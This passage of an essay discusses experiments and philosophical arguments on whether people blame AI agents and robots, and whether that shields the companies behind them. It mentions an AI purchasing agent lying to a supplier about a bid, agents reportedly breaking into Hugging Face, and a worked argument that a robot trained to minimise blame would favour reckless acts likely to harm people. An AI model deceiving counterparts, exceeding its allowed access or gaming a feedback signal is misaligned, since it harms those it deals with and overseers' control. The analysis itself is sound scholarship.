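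- Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.
- Jarvis knew about the pollution or didn't.
- A dry season led to severe pollution and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

The researchers recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who answered too fast or failed an attention check. Each participant read one of twelve versions and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted and wanted to pollute it.

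Participants rated wrongness about the same overall for the human, the company and the robot. Whether Jarvis knew mattered most. Setting aside the variation due to the other factors, knowledge explained about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the type of agent only about 4 per cent. Participants also attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three, and on average they didn't agree that any version of Jarvis wanted to pollute the water.

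Stuart and Kneer then tested whether people meant this literally by asking participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants didn't prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, as they should have if they spoke of its knowledge only as a figure of speech. The researchers conclude that people literally credit such systems with mental states.

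The experiment supports this conclusion less well than it seems. In half of the versions, the story said "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed that the robot knew were partly repeating what they had read. They also rated each wording separately and could agree with all four. Their ratings for *knew* with and without quotation marks were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97, so they may have ignored the punctuation. The results do show that when people decide how much to blame a machine, they use its stated knowledge much as they use a person's.

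Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it didn't, which Stuart and Kneer call the *inverse outcome effect*. Human beings usually get more blame when the outcome is bad. The overall pattern was statistically clear, but the difference between the robot's two outcomes was only just significant when it knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not quite significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody gets hurt, people want to hold a human being responsible, and so become less willing to blame the robot.

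If the effect is real, it would make blame a dangerous training signal. Suppose people give a robot 5 points of blame for a reckless act that turns out harmless, and 4 points if it hurts someone. If the chance of harm is *h*, the robot can expect

5(1 − *h*) + 4*h* = 5 − *h*

points of blame. A robot trained only to minimise blame would then prefer the reckless act that was more likely to hurt someone. Stuart and Kneer mention this danger, which is a good reason not to let an AI agent learn from blame without correcting for how people hand it out.

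In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots for causing harm, although they didn't credit the machines with mental states or think that punishment would deter them or give them what they deserved.

These experiments predate ChatGPT, and their participants judged imaginary machines. A supplier who has exchanged thirty emails with a purchasing agent might judge it differently than participants judged a robot farmer after reading a paragraph about it.

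Even perfect data about whom people blame couldn't establish whether an AI agent is blameworthy. If nine in ten people blame the negotiating agent, this shows that people are inclined to blame it, but they may all be making the mistake that Stuart and Kneer describe. The data matter more to someone who justifies blame by its effects, because she needs to know what those effects are, such as whether blaming the agent makes people more lenient toward the firm.

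### Does blaming the agent let the firm off?

The philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, thinks that blaming AI systems is a dangerous mistake. He sees an AI system as a tool built by people with interests, often commercial ones, and argues that the more we treat it as a moral agent, the more easily its makers can avoid responsibility. He thinks we encourage this when we say that chatbots "hallucinate" and call them assistants and companions.

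On this view, the supplier helps the firm when he calls the agent a liar, because the firm can then apologise for its agent's behaviour, switch to another model and keep the $8,000.

There is some evidence that blame does shift in this way. Stuart and Kneer report earlier findings that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. Their own experiment can't confirm this because they asked participants only about Jarvis, not about Shill & Co. They hope that the inverse outcome effect will limit the problem, since people seem to blame the machine less in the cases where it matters most that someone is held accountable. But the result is borderline, so it supports this hope only weakly.

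Blame can be shared, as a lying salesman and the manager who knowingly sent him out both deserve it. But Wasserziehr worries that in practice, because public attention is limited, blaming a machine will draw attention away from the company behind it, which the company may welcome. California bars defendants in civil cases from shifting blame to an AI in this way, but companies can still do so in press releases.

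Blaming an AI agent doesn't always deflect blame from the company that built it. Headlines called the agents that broke into Hugging Face "rogue", yet several states began investigating OpenAI and California sued it. Talk of misbehaving agents may even have made OpenAI look worse, because it had built them and was supposed to control them.

Altehenger and Menges accept as legitimate the worry that blaming an AI system could protect guilty humans, and they make three replies. First, their reason for blaming AI systems can be outweighed, so sometimes we should blame only the designer or the company. Second, sometimes no human is blameworthy, so blaming the machine protects nobody. Third, it may sometimes be right to blame the machine even though this might benefit a guilty human, because a victim needs support immediately and the human isn't there.

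The second reply works only if we already know that no human is at fault, and we often learn this only after a long investigation. If people have already blamed the machine, that investigation may never happen, so it would be safer to look for human fault first. The third reply fits the robot waiter well, because the customer the robot ignores is standing there, and scolding the robot shows him that others have noticed the slight.

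The supplier has less need to address his complaint to the agent. He can just as easily write to the head of purchasing, "your agent lied to me, and I want to know what you are going to do about it." That protests against the false bid and keeps attention on the firm. Other suppliers would learn as much from this letter as from one addressed to the agent, and the head of purchasing can authorise a refund.
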